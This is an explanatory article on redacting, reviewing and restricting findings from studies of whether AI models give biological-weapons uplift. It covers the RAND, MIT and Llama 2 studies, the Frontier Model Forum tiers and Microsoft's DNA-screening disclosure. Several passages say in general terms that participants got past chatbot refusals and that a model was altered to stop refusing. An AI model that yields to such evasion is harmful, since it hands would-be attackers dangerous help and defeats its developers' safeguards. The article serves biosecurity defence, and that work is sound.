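# Handling sensitive findings in research on AI and biological weapons: redaction, review and restricted release

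## What makes a finding about AI and biological weapons sensitive

Since 2023, researchers at think tanks, universities and AI companies have tested whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. Most of the tests concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Governments and developers want the results because they help them judge which models are safe to release, and with what safeguards. But a full account of a test can contain material that would help an attacker, so the researchers have to decide how much to publish and who may read the rest.

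Many of these tests try to measure *uplift*, which is how much better a person can do a task with an AI model's help than without it. An *uplift study* measures this by experiment. Suppose twenty people who have never baked try to make a sourdough loaf. All of them may search the internet, but only ten may also ask a chatbot. If four people without the chatbot and seven with it produce a decent loaf, the chatbot group did better by 30 percentage points, though with groups this small, luck could account for much of the gap. *Red teaming* is a looser kind of testing, in which people act as attackers and see how much the model will help them.

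In the baking study, the organisers wrote a marking scheme that sets out what a correct recipe looks like, the participants wrote recipes, the chatbot produced transcripts, and the graders noted where each recipe went wrong. If the study had been about a pathogen instead of bread, all of these documents would be sensitive. The marking scheme would be a set of correct answers written by experts, and the graders' notes would be corrections to a failed plan. If the model at first refused to answer, the transcripts would also record the wording that changed its response. Even if the model performed poorly, the documents would not be safe to release, because the marking scheme would still be correct. Teams at RAND, a US research organisation, and at MIT both had to deal with this problem in 2023.

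Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Information Hazards*, a 2011 typology by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An *information hazard* is the risk that spreading true information will help someone cause harm. Posting the door code of the office bicycle shed on a public board, for example, creates a small information hazard. An *attention hazard* is the risk created by pointing out which publicly known facts or methods are dangerous. Suppose a town puts the floor plans of all its buildings online and nobody reads them. If a newspaper then prints a list of the three doors that do not lock, it discloses nothing new, but a burglar no longer has to search the plans to find them.

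Attention hazards weaken the common argument that AI test results can be published because the model learned everything from public text. A malicious reader with little training would have to search through many papers, most of them useless for the purpose, and a report that identifies the useful ones saves that work. Bostrom adds that an idea alone, or a demonstration that something is possible, can be enough guidance for a developer with the right skills. So even a one-line finding that a model helped people with one stage of a task and not another reveals some information of this kind.

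### Why rules for materials handle information badly

The fullest treatment of the problem in biology predates the AI tests. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Lewis, Millett and colleagues argued that biological information is becoming a bigger security concern than biological material, and that existing rules are poorly suited to it. They worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Johns Hopkins health security centre.

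A laboratory can lock up its vials, count them and control who has access to them, but it cannot do the same with information once it has been released. Rules for materials also depend on lists. The US policy that Lewis and colleagues examined applied only to work that both fell into one of seven types of experiment and used an organism from a subset of an official list. Work outside that scope, such as an uplift study in which volunteers type plans into a laptop and no organism is used, can still yield hazardous information.

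It is hard to better define which findings are sensitive because much of biology is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge can be used for medicine or for attack. Knowing how a common drug works could help someone make a pathogen that resists it, while an alarming result may prompt a new treatment. Each result also adds a little to work that is already public.

The hazard also depends on who is likely to misuse the finding. One person can exploit a flaw in banking software, but only something like a state could use even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons. Lewis and colleagues reason that if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, easily discovered facts can circulate widely, because those attackers probably know them already. If the likely attackers are many and unskilled, publicising even an easily discovered fact is risky, because many of them would never have found it themselves.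 Uplift studies with novices concern this second group, for which the argument that "anyone could look it up" is least reassuring.

Openness and secrecy can both backfire. Japan concluded from the Geneva Protocol, the treaty that renounced the use of biological weapons, that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and it went on to build and use them. American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. Both are large-scale attention hazards, and neither involved technical details. Late attempts at secrecy can be worse than none, because a public dispute over whether a paper should have been published draws attention to it.

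### Mousepox, bird flu and botulinum toxin H

Lewis and colleagues test these ideas on three cases. In 2001 an Australian team trying to control mouse populations reported that a genetically altered mousepox virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so readers feared that the same change might let smallpox overcome its vaccine. The Australian government judged it safer to publish, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without seeing the danger. Critics thought the paper brought society only risk, while others credited it with prompting work on smallpox drugs by showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough. Two researchers at the same institution objected that anyone could have predicted the result, in which case the decision should have been made before the experiment.

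The second dispute began in September 2011, when the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. A US government advisory board recommended against publication, and a moratorium on such research followed. Supporters of disclosure argued that health agencies could watch wild strains for the same mutations. By 2018 the World Health Organization had counted 860 confirmed human infections with H5N1, 454 of them fatal. Lewis and colleagues treat nature as one of the "bad actors", because withholding findings to hinder a human attacker also leaves health agencies less prepared for a natural pandemic. They consider the argument largely unresolved.

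Withholding evidence can hide a mistake about how dangerous a finding is, as happened with botulinum toxin H. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of this nerve poison that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they kept the genetic sequence out of public databases until a treatment existed. This precaution also limited the number of groups who could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked and that the toxin was less novel than the first reports had suggested. The same risk arises whenever an AI developer asks outsiders to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence.

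### What Lewis and colleagues recommend

They advise predicting which projects are likely to produce hazardous information, and deciding how to handle it, before the work starts. They also offer several rules of thumb for judging a piece of information.

- It is highly hazardous only if it adds a significant capacity for harm to what is already widely available.
- Where an attacker needs several pieces of a puzzle, the piece that is hardest to find is the most dangerous. It may be practical know-how and not an experimental result.
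- Information that can stand in for some other resource an attacker lacks deserves extra caution.
- The hazard changes with time, for instance when a technique is about to become cheap.
- Uncertainty about the hazard is a reason for caution, because an underestimate costs more than an overestimate. It follows that information which clarifies the hazard is very valuable.

They then ask researchers to explain how, and how much, the information would help good and bad actors, considering the worst plausible case. For botulinum toxin H, the worst case was a new weapon of terror that would be hard to spread widely, so the balance may have favoured at least limited disclosure. For mousepox, it was a vaccine-resistant smallpox that would threaten civilisation, so the argument that publication "raises the alarm" had to be stronger.

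The third recommendation from Lewis and colleagues is to disclose information in the way that most disadvantages plausible bad actors relative to good ones. This allows options between full publication and silence. Researchers can verify who gets access. They can avoid pointing out a misuse that a reader might infer, or write in jargon that professionals follow more easily than others do. They can also rely on the fact that papers seldom convey tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill people learn in the lab. Lewis and colleagues warn that such obscurity may not last.

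The paper predates the AI studies, so applying it to them is an inference. Lewis has since returned to the general subject in a World Bank chapter with Williams and other colleagues (Williams, Lewis and colleagues, in *Biosafety and Biosecurity*). The chapter mentions that language model developers have voiced concern that stronger models could give dangerous help, and it separately suggests that journals might publish risky research only in part. It does not combine these points into advice on reporting AI tests.

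Most of the advice still applies to AI research. The first rule of thumb is close to the definition of uplift, and it covers the report as well as the model, because a published study has its own uplift, measured against what its readers could already find. An AI team is also unusually well placed to plan ahead, because the team itself writes the dangerous questions and answers. The rule about time becomes stricter, since a newer model may be able to complete a fragment of a plan that was useless to a novice when it was published. The advice about jargon applies least well, because jargon offers little protection once any reader can paste a paragraph into a chatbot and ask for a plain explanation.

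### Horsepox and the unilateralist's curse

All of this assumes that one careful team decides whether to publish. In practice, several teams may have the same finding, and the team that judges it most favourably can make it public even if the others would withhold it.

Horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, became the standard example after a team led by the virologist David Evans built it from synthetic DNA. Evans described the work at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016, and coverage in the journal *Science* drew wide attention to it in July 2017. Two leading journals rejected the paper before PLOS One published it in January 2018, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018). The journalist Ed Yong reports in *A Controversial Virus Study Reveals a Critical Flaw in How Science Is Done* that several concerned parties had written to journals urging them not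 to publish. The paper needed only one journal to accept it, so the first two journals, whatever their reasons for refusing, could not keep it out of print.

Experts disagreed about how much harm publishing the horsepox synthesis did. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist whose group later tested language models, called it an information hazard in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) because the published methods led to press coverage that spelled out the implications for everyone else. *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, by DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, took a milder view, judging that such work would remain technically difficult even after publication, which limits who could misuse it. Gigi Gronvall also co-wrote *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, so the milder view does not reflect a lack of concern about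 such hazards.

*Horsepox synthesis* (Lewis, 2018) asked whether synthesizing horsepox was a case of the *unilateralist's curse*, in which one scientist out of a hundred goes ahead with work that ought to be left alone. The term comes from *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). When many parties can each release something alone, the most optimistic one decides, so release happens too often, even if nobody is selfish or biased. In one of the paper's examples, a sports team plans a surprise party for its coach, and a single player who thinks it would be more fun to tell the coach can spoil the surprise.

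In their model each of *N* agents estimates the value of an action, and each estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the action is in fact harmful, each agent has some probability *p* of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that nobody makes the mistake is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance that at least one agent goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten research groups hold the same hazardous finding, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it, the chance that at least one releases it is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). With five groups the chance is about 41%, and with twenty it is about 88%.

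The 65% figure assumes that the groups make mistakes independently. Real groups read the same papers, consult the same few experts and feel the same pressure to publish, so their mistakes tend to coincide. If all ten always judged alike, the chance of release would be 10%, the same as for a single group. An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose half of all hazardous findings look harmless, and each group misjudges them 19% of the time, while the other half are obviously dangerous, and each group misjudges them 1% of the time. The average error rate is still 10%, but the chance of a release falls from 65% to about 49%. Shared errors are also harder to catch, because when groups err together nobody is left to object, and a second opinion from someone with the same training catches little.

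Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which agents in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They might pool their reasoning first, although sharing an information hazard for discussion may itself disclose it. They might each demand a wider margin of benefit before acting, on the assumption that the others are more doubtful. Or they might defer to a vote or an institution. Giving every member a veto would reverse the bias instead of removing it. If any of ten reviewers can block a paper, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe paper hazardous, the group will block about 65% of safe papers.

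*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that, historically, much progress came from people who ignored their peers, and Bostrom and colleagues raise the same objection to their own argument. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, when most colleagues with the same access presumably would not have. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some recklessness did them good. The objection has real force against secrecy about policy but less against secrecy about technical instructions, because the public gains little from the technical detail itself and a group that waits can still publish later, whereas publication cannot be undone.

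### The costs of secrecy

Caution about information hazards can also become an unexamined habit, as Crawford, Adamson and Ladish complained in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. They take the risks of sharing seriously and sort them by what spreads (a new idea, or the details needed to carry out a known one) and by whom it reaches (a malicious person, or a careless one). Careless people matter because a researcher who describes a line of work as too dangerous to pursue may inspire an over-optimistic colleague to pursue it. But the three writers had also seen people shut down conversations about disease by calling the topic an information hazard, even when the information was already available.

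Withholding a finding can also cause harm. Defenders cannot prepare for a threat that they may not discuss, and potential newcomers who see no work in a field choose another. Dangerous work also continues when nobody outside hears of it. In one hypothetical example, an academic decides not to publish evidence that a strain of bacteria often escapes from seemingly secure laboratories, and researchers elsewhere then start working with the strain under lax containment. In a real near miss from the early 1970s, a graduate student mentioned her laboratory's plans to students from elsewhere, which led an outside scientist to warn her supervisor of dangers that the laboratory had not thought through. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it, as when the singer Barbra Streisand tried to have a photograph of her house removed from a website where almost nobody had looked at it.

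Lewis replied beneath the essay, mostly agreeing about which topics are risky but doubting that fear of information hazards explains most of the silence. Lewis wrote that much of biosecurity is politically delicate, and that experts are often discreet because a clumsy public remark can lose them the cooperation of governments and industry. Similarly, a company that withholds an AI test result on security grounds may also have commercial or reputational reasons to do so. Lewis also advised people who are unsure about a piece of information to check with someone else, because anyone can easily misjudge these things.

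The people who lose out when findings from an AI test are withheld are fairly easy to identify. They include developers who could repair a weak safeguard, officials who must decide whether a model needs restrictions, and other researchers who might spot a flaw in the comparison. Most of them need to know how the test worked and what it found, but far fewer need the answer key.

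## Deciding what to cut from a published study

The documents that an AI biology test produces vary widely in how much they would help an attacker, so evaluators can decide separately how widely to share each one. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, published a scheme for doing this, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, based on discussions with experts. The scheme recommends that, by default, evaluators share an item more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so will create neither an information hazard nor an attention hazard.

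### The three tiers

| Tier | Who may read it | What goes in it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, scientific field, outline of the methods, participants' background, models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, limitations, and the methods and results of tests that use public question sets |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, go-between organisations | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed analysis of results\*, techniques used to strengthen the model\* |
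| Private | The developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model\*, training data, private datasets |

An asterisk marks an item that may change tier depending on what the test finds. A *threat model* describes who might attack, with what, and by which steps.

For many items, the tier depends on the level of detail. An evaluator can tell the public that a test asked people to troubleshoot laboratory procedures, and print one sample question with the name of the virus removed, while keeping the full set of questions private. The same approach works for the techniques used to get the best performance out of a model, such as extra training or added software tools. Many of the experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted those techniques made public, but too few agreed for the Forum to put them in the public tier. It suggests publishing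 only the number of hours spent on the work, or a general principle such as "the model could use tools". Readers need some information about this work because a weak attempt to draw out a model's abilities will make the model look safer than it is.

The asterisks are the hardest part of the scheme to apply. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to name the models they tested, but not if the results show that a particular model has a weakness that could significantly raise the risk of an attack. Elsewhere it advises naming any model that is already available to the public, because outside security experts can then help to fix the problem. An evaluator who finds a serious weakness in a public model therefore has two pieces of advice that point in opposite directions. (For weaknesses that a developer can repair, the Forum's answer is to wait for the repair.)

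A further difficulty, which the Forum does not discuss, is that readers can take a missing name as a sign of a bad result if evaluators name models only when the results are good. Evaluators could avoid this by deciding before the test what they will publish whatever the result, in line with the advice from Lewis and colleagues to plan for hazardous findings in advance. But they would then lose the flexibility that the asterisks are meant to provide.

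### RAND's 2024 study, sorted by tier

RAND completed its best-known test before the tiers existed, but most of its choices fit them. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024) reported whether language models had helped people plan an attack, compared with the internet alone. Fifteen teams of three played the attackers, and each team had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan. Twelve teams made up the main comparison. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model, a different one for each team. The study used the other three teams, all with a model, to test how much members' backgrounds mattered.

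Eight judges, four of them experts in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues then combined the biology score *B* and the operational score *O* into a single viability score:

V = √(B × O)

This formula penalises lopsided plans. A plan that scores 5 on one count and 1 on the other gets about 2.2, while a plan that scores 3 on both gets 3.

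Plans made with a model averaged 3.30 and plans made with the internet alone averaged 3.52, a difference of 0.22 points. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). With so few teams, the study could detect only differences of about one point or more. None of the plans reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale.

The table sets what Mouton and colleagues did with each part of the study beside the closest tier in the later scheme.

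| Part of the study | What readers received | Closest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Question, design, teams' backgrounds | Published | Public |
| Scores and statistical tests | Published for each scenario and model | Public, depending on the result |
| Limitations | Published | Public |
| Scenarios | Short descriptions of the imagined attackers and their aims | Outline public, full version for trusted networks |
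| Names of the two models | Withheld; the report calls them A and B | Public, depending on the result |
| Prompts behind the quoted answers | Rewritten to hide how the teams got past refusals | Private |
| Model outputs | Excerpts from four conversations | Public only where harmless |
| The plans and full transcripts | Not printed | Trusted networks or private |

Withholding the models' names is the one clear mismatch. Mouton and colleagues explain in a note that they were interested in language models in general and did not want individual examples to "foster misconceptions" about the risk or quality of any particular model. This reason concerns fairness rather than security, and it probably would not have met the Forum's standard, since the study found no significant uplift and the Forum favours naming models in that case.

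There was a security argument for withholding the models' names. One model refused many detailed questions, while some of the teams using the other found its safeguards easy to get around, so readers would have known which product to try if RAND had named the second. RAND could have avoided this by naming both models without revealing which was A and which was B. Readers would still have learned what generation of technology the result applied to, which is important for a finding about models from the summer of 2023.

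### What a reader of the RAND study can check

Readers can check the study's statistics without seeing any sensitive details, because the report includes all twelve viability scores. A standard test that allows the two groups to vary by different amounts reproduces the published p-value of 0.64. The same scores give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better, so the data are compatible with a moderate benefit from the models. Mouton and colleagues estimate that detecting a gap of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large, but a recalculation from their scores, assuming the same spread and mix of teams, gives closer to sixteen times.

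Without the plans, nobody outside the project can check whether the judges were right to give a plan a 3, or whether two plans with the same score failed for the same reason. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought the reasons for failure could matter more than the scores, because comparing them systematically might show where to put safeguards. The Forum's scheme would restrict such an analysis to trusted readers. Mouton and colleagues wanted future studies to split the scores into finer categories, since two plans can both get a 4 for biology on quite different grounds.

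Readers must also take on trust the claim that the models' most troubling answers "generally mirror information readily available" online. RAND cited public sources for the examples it printed, but it chose those examples from a much larger set of logs. Because RAND did not name the models, other researchers cannot ask the same models the same questions. Walsh also made this complaint, adding that with the names, researchers could see whether different models give the same answer and whether models with certain characteristics are more capable.

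Walsh also criticized RAND for announcing in its press material that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, when the study had tested only the writing of plans. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in the report itself, writing that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The limitations section is among the safest parts of a study to publish in full, and for a result like this one it is also among the most useful.

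Even a high-level result is hard to keep free of hazard. In the study by Mouton and colleagues, the best-scoring of the 15 teams consisted of people with long experience of language models. (Fewer judges scored its plan, and they did so without the group discussion that lowered other teams' scores.) After reading the team's logs and talking to its members, the researchers concluded that its score came mainly from careful reading of published research and not from the model. This finding is useful to policymakers because it suggests that restricting chatbots would leave attackers with another source of help. It is also a mild attention hazard, because a would-be attacker could learn from it where to focus their effort. RAND published the finding but left out the reading list, which seems sensible.

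### Excerpts without a comparison

RAND's excerpts had caused more alarm three months earlier, when they appeared without scores. RAND published an interim report from the project on 16 October 2023. In its abstract, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, the researchers wrote that AI could generate "concerning text" and left its practical effect to future research. The next day, RAND's newsletter item *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023) described two of the conversations and added that it "remains to be seen" whether the models posed a threat beyond what was already online.

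*AIs could help plan biological attacks, research finds*, a news item from the British engineering body IET, opened by presenting the RAND report as a warning that chatbots could facilitate attacks, then described what the models had discussed. IET also reported that RAND had not revealed which models it used.

In the January report, Mouton and colleagues returned to both conversations from the newsletter and classed them as "unfortunate" but not harmful. By then readers could compare them with the scores of teams that had only the internet. Any hazard in an excerpt exists from the day it is published, but the excerpt is weak evidence of uplift until there is a comparison. Researchers therefore have a reason to hold excerpts back until the comparison is finished, even if the excerpts have passed a check for dangerous details. An interim report could still give governments and developers an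 early warning, and so more time to act, by describing the design and the general concern without quoting the models.

### The MIT classroom exercise

In June 2023, a group at MIT published *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). It describes a class in which students without a scientific background spent one hour asking chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. The students worked in three groups of three or four, and anyone with graduate training in science sat out. The paper names several of the chatbots, including GPT-4 and Bard, and the four viruses they suggested. It also summarises the advice the students received at each stage and how they got past refusals. Under the Forum's later scheme, the description of the participants and the outline of the exercise would have been public, but much of the stage-by-stage account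 would have gone to trusted readers, and the ways past refusals to the developers.

Soice and colleagues explained in their methods section that they published their results because they found them worrying and wanted others to be able to fix the weakness. They judged the risk tolerable because none of the viruses that a reader could realistically obtain was likely to cause a pandemic, even if released deliberately. Many papers don't include such an explicit argument about the worst plausible case.

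However, the argument supports publishing the names of the viruses better than it supports publishing the rest, because it covers only those viruses. The group mainly warned that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified some. If that is right, a general account of how the chatbots helped could become more dangerous later, when someone describes a worse virus, and nobody could withdraw the account by then.

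The paper also has gaps unrelated to security. Soice and colleagues called the work a qualitative classroom exercise without "replicate prompts and detailed records", and they based the manuscript on what each group reported at the end of the hour. Even a reviewer with full security clearance could not find out how often a chatbot refused or how many attempts an answer took. The exercise also had no group restricted to search engines, so it could not measure uplift.

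Readers can't tell redacted records from records that were never collected. Researchers can easily prevent this confusion by listing what they are withholding and, separately, what they never collected. Soice and colleagues were candid about this, so readers can treat their paper as an early warning that does little to settle how much the chatbots helped.

### Redacting the labels and keeping the counts

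Esvelt's group was much more careful about what it printed in its follow-up later in 2023, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). The study used Meta's Llama 2, a model with public *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Seventeen participants put openly malicious questions to the normal version and to one altered to stop it from refusing. The normal version usually refused, and the altered one nearly always tried to answer.

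As a precaution, Gopal and colleagues chose a historical influenza virus as the target because they estimated a chance of about 95% that population immunity would stop it from spreading. They privately made a checklist of the information someone would need to obtain the virus, then compared the participants' chat logs with it. No participant found everything in the one to three hours available, though one came very close.

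Gopal and colleagues published a chart that shows each piece of key information as a blank bubble, with small symbols counting the participants who found it. They removed the labels to avoid outlining routes that may not be obvious. The redaction lets readers see how far participants got without learning what they found. But readers cannot judge whether the items on the checklist were the important ones, or whether a participant's answer was good enough to count. The group also left out the detailed chat logs and offered to share further logs, case by case, with readers who have a legitimate interest. The paper still contains some sensitive material, because it includes short examples of the altered model's answers.

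Under the Forum's scheme, a weakness in a model is usually kept secret until the developer has fixed it. Waiting achieves less with open-weight models, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. For these models, a warning is most useful before the next release.

Critics objected that this study, too, had no group using only a search engine. One author agreed online that such a group would have made the work substantially more rigorous, and that without it the paper did not show that existing open models significantly raise the risk from non-experts. The author stood by the claim about more capable future models. The author added that the team could still consider running a search-only group afterwards because the paper had omitted most details of how to obtain the virus. Had those details been public, participants in that group could have found them in the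 paper. The author acknowledged that publishing the control late might bias it somewhat, but only against the alarming conclusion.

More disclosure could not have supplied the missing comparison. Releasing every chat log would have increased the hazard without answering the main objection.

### Newer studies and older assumptions

Decisions about what to cut also depend on assumptions about what readers can do with written information alone. Many biologists have been reassured by the need for tacit knowledge. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which RAND published almost two years after its null result, challenges the importance of that barrier. Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security, and that language models can put into words much of what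 a technical project needs to succeed. Their argument is about AI models, but if they are right, a written fragment that seemed harmless because readers would still need the skills deserves a second look before publication.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised uplift trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. It discloses the size of the trial, the kind of participant, the generation of models and the main result, that help from the models made no significant difference to completing a core set of tasks. All of this belongs in the Forum's public tier. The detailed laboratory instructions and records of individual conversations would need more care, even after a null result.

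*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* concerns work done on a computer, where hazardous details are harder to cut without losing evidence. In a laboratory trial, researchers can report whether someone completed a physical task without publishing how to do it. In a computer-based test, the questions and correct answers are the evidence that the test was fair, and the Frontier Model Forum's scheme would withhold them from the public where they are hazardous. Publishing the type of task, the number of participants and the scores still lets readers check the calculations, but they need someone with access to the questions to tell them whether a high score means anything.

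## Review before publication and release to selected readers

Authors who have cut sensitive details from their own draft usually want to publish it, and they know the material too well to read it as a stranger would, so someone else has to check whether they cut enough. US government review is tied to lists of organisms and experiments and covers only federally funded research, so many institutions that test AI models have to arrange their own checks.

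### Who reviews a draft

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) is a preprint from RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats. It sets out a review procedure in which the leader of every project assesses the project for information hazards three times.

- With the proposal, the leader fills in a form of ten questions, which takes under half an hour. A leader who expects no hazard can skip most of the follow-up questions.
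- Within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the midpoint, the leader answers sixteen more detailed questions, which takes about an hour.
- At the end, before publication, the leader repeats both forms, and managers compare the answers with the earlier ones to catch hazards that nobody predicted.

The leader scores the likelihood of misuse and the severity of the consequences from 1 to 5. The averages of these scores place the project on a five-by-five grid, and each area of the grid has a recommendation. In the preprint's example, a project with a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 2 can go ahead, but the team should publish its results without the methods or the sensitive data.

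The grid is crude for events that are unlikely but very severe, which include most of the worst cases in biology. It gives a 1% chance of misuse and a 0.01% chance the same lowest likelihood score, although for the same harm the expected damage is a hundred times greater at 1%. The preprint acknowledges this and recommends estimating the expected harm of such events directly.

For difficult cases, managers can convene a Biosecurity Review Board of internal and outside experts. The board meets only at their request and may recommend full publication, a redacted version, restricted release or no release. Managers make the final decision, so it stays inside the centre. RAND tried the questions in a tabletop exercise and in dry runs on its own projects, but the preprint presents the procedure as a proposal and does not list any studies whose publication changed because of it. It suggests that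 institutions consider publishing anonymised case summaries or totals, which would show outsiders how often review makes a difference.

Less is public about review at other organisations. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* explains why a test might have to stay private, and Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes how experts graded one of the company's trials. Neither publication identifies who checks drafts for hazards before publication, though both organisations may have a procedure.

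Formal review also does little for a student who is unsure whether to post an idea online. One proposal is an advice line that would let newcomers to biosecurity text a trusted person to ask whether something is an information hazard and where, if anywhere, they may discuss it. Newcomers find this hard to learn by watching others, because experienced people set different limits and cannot always explain a decision without repeating the hazardous part. An advice line would be much quicker than a review board, but newcomers would have to disclose the idea to ask about it, and the answer would depend on one person's judgement.

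### Private reports and waiting for a fix

A reviewer may approve a finding for publication but delay its release. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often tell the company privately and wait for a fix before making the flaw public. Esvelt (2025) reported in *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse*, a set of slides for the California Assembly, that AI developers had done the equivalent many times. Red teamers got "closed" models to disclose dangerous material, and the developers then patched them to prevent this. A closed model runs on the developer's own computers, so one change reaches every user.

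The Frontier Model Forum advises waiting for a repair before publishing, but only up to a time limit, such as 12 months, so that a slow developer cannot delay publication indefinitely. Waiting for a repair works less well in biology than in software. A patch stops one model from giving a dangerous answer, but the answer is still correct, and another company's model may still give it. After a repair, researchers can usually say more about how the model failed, but they have no new reason to publish the answer itself.

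Developers cannot repair open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so any danger has to be identified earlier. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024), in advice to the US standards agency NIST, recommended testing a model before release both with and without its safeguards. They suggested that standards might bar developers from openly releasing a model that stays below a danger threshold only because of its safeguards.

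A private warning can spread dangerous information. Esvelt expected that developers would refuse to withhold a model without strong evidence of catastrophic harm, and that supplying this evidence would almost certainly mean disclosing a way to cause the harm. An expert whom RAND consulted for its preprint warned that researchers can do little to control information once they have given it to a government, even on a "need-to-know" basis. Testers can reduce the risk by first describing how severe a finding is, and giving the method only to a named person who needs it to fix the problem.

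### Microsoft's paper on DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order check their customers' requests for dangerous sequences. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at the company, found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce sequences that these checks missed. The first repairs took only a week or two, but the researchers kept their findings from the public for more than a year. They were studying specialised biology software, but they faced the same decision about what to publish as researchers who study chatbots.

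They disclosed it in stages.

- **October 2023:** Horvitz and Wittmann wrote an internal report, which the project page, *The Paraphrase Project*, dates to 27 October. They showed their results to a few trusted contacts, including some in government, and asked DNA companies to test their screening.
- **About July 2024:** The team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members, about the weakness and where to get the improved software.
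- **December 2024:** The team posted a preprint that left out many details.
- **October 2025:** The journal *Science* published the full paper.

A White House adviser on biosecurity was among the early readers. According to *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, the adviser brought the paper to a workshop and told Horvitz, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

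Wittmann said in a Microsoft Research podcast that the team wrote the paper within a month, expanded it within two, and then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to include and how to release it. Some of that time overlapped with work on broader repairs. But DNA companies had the improved software by about July 2024, and the public waited roughly another 15 months for the full paper, mainly because of decisions about disclosure and the journal's review.

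Some experts advising the team thought that nobody could build defences without the details, while others thought that the worst consequences were too severe to justify sharing anything. The journal's reviewers then asked for some of the sensitive details that the team had withheld. The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because it was too vague to reproduce, while the podcast mentions only the reviewers' request. Scientific reviewers want to know whether another laboratory could repeat the work, which is the same possibility that worries hazard reviewers.

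Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the solution, a form of restricted release. The paper is public, but the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) holds the sensitive material and decides who may see it. The material is divided into three tiers. The lowest contains the altered protein sequences, the next adds a record of which ones the screening caught, and the highest contains the software. For each item, the authors asked whether publishing it would help an attacker more than the tools already available online. The comparison also let them restore a lot of information that the preprint had omitted. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said in the podcast that readers from the field found the paper more convincing than earlier warnings because it included data.

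The terms of access cover the application and what happens afterwards.

- Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.
- Approved users sign an agreement for the material they receive, including a promise not to disclose it.
- Rejected applicants receive the reasons and can contest them.
- IBBIS can declassify material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.
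- Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running indefinitely.

Alexanian said that the rules are meant to identify people who should be kept out, and that most researchers with a good reason should get in. This makes the system more useful to critics than an informal offer to share data "on request", because an author can ignore requests. But the gatekeeper has ties to the authors, since Alexanian co-wrote the paper and Microsoft's money supports the programme. The non-disclosure terms could also stop a critic from showing the public exactly what is wrong with the analysis.

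The delay worked partly because a few dozen companies did much of the screening, so the team could warn many of the defenders without telling everyone else. But the delay also meant that the AI tools in the study were two years old by publication. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, a co-author, wanted a similar study every six months to find out whether the repairs still worked.

### A proposal to restrict new pathogen data

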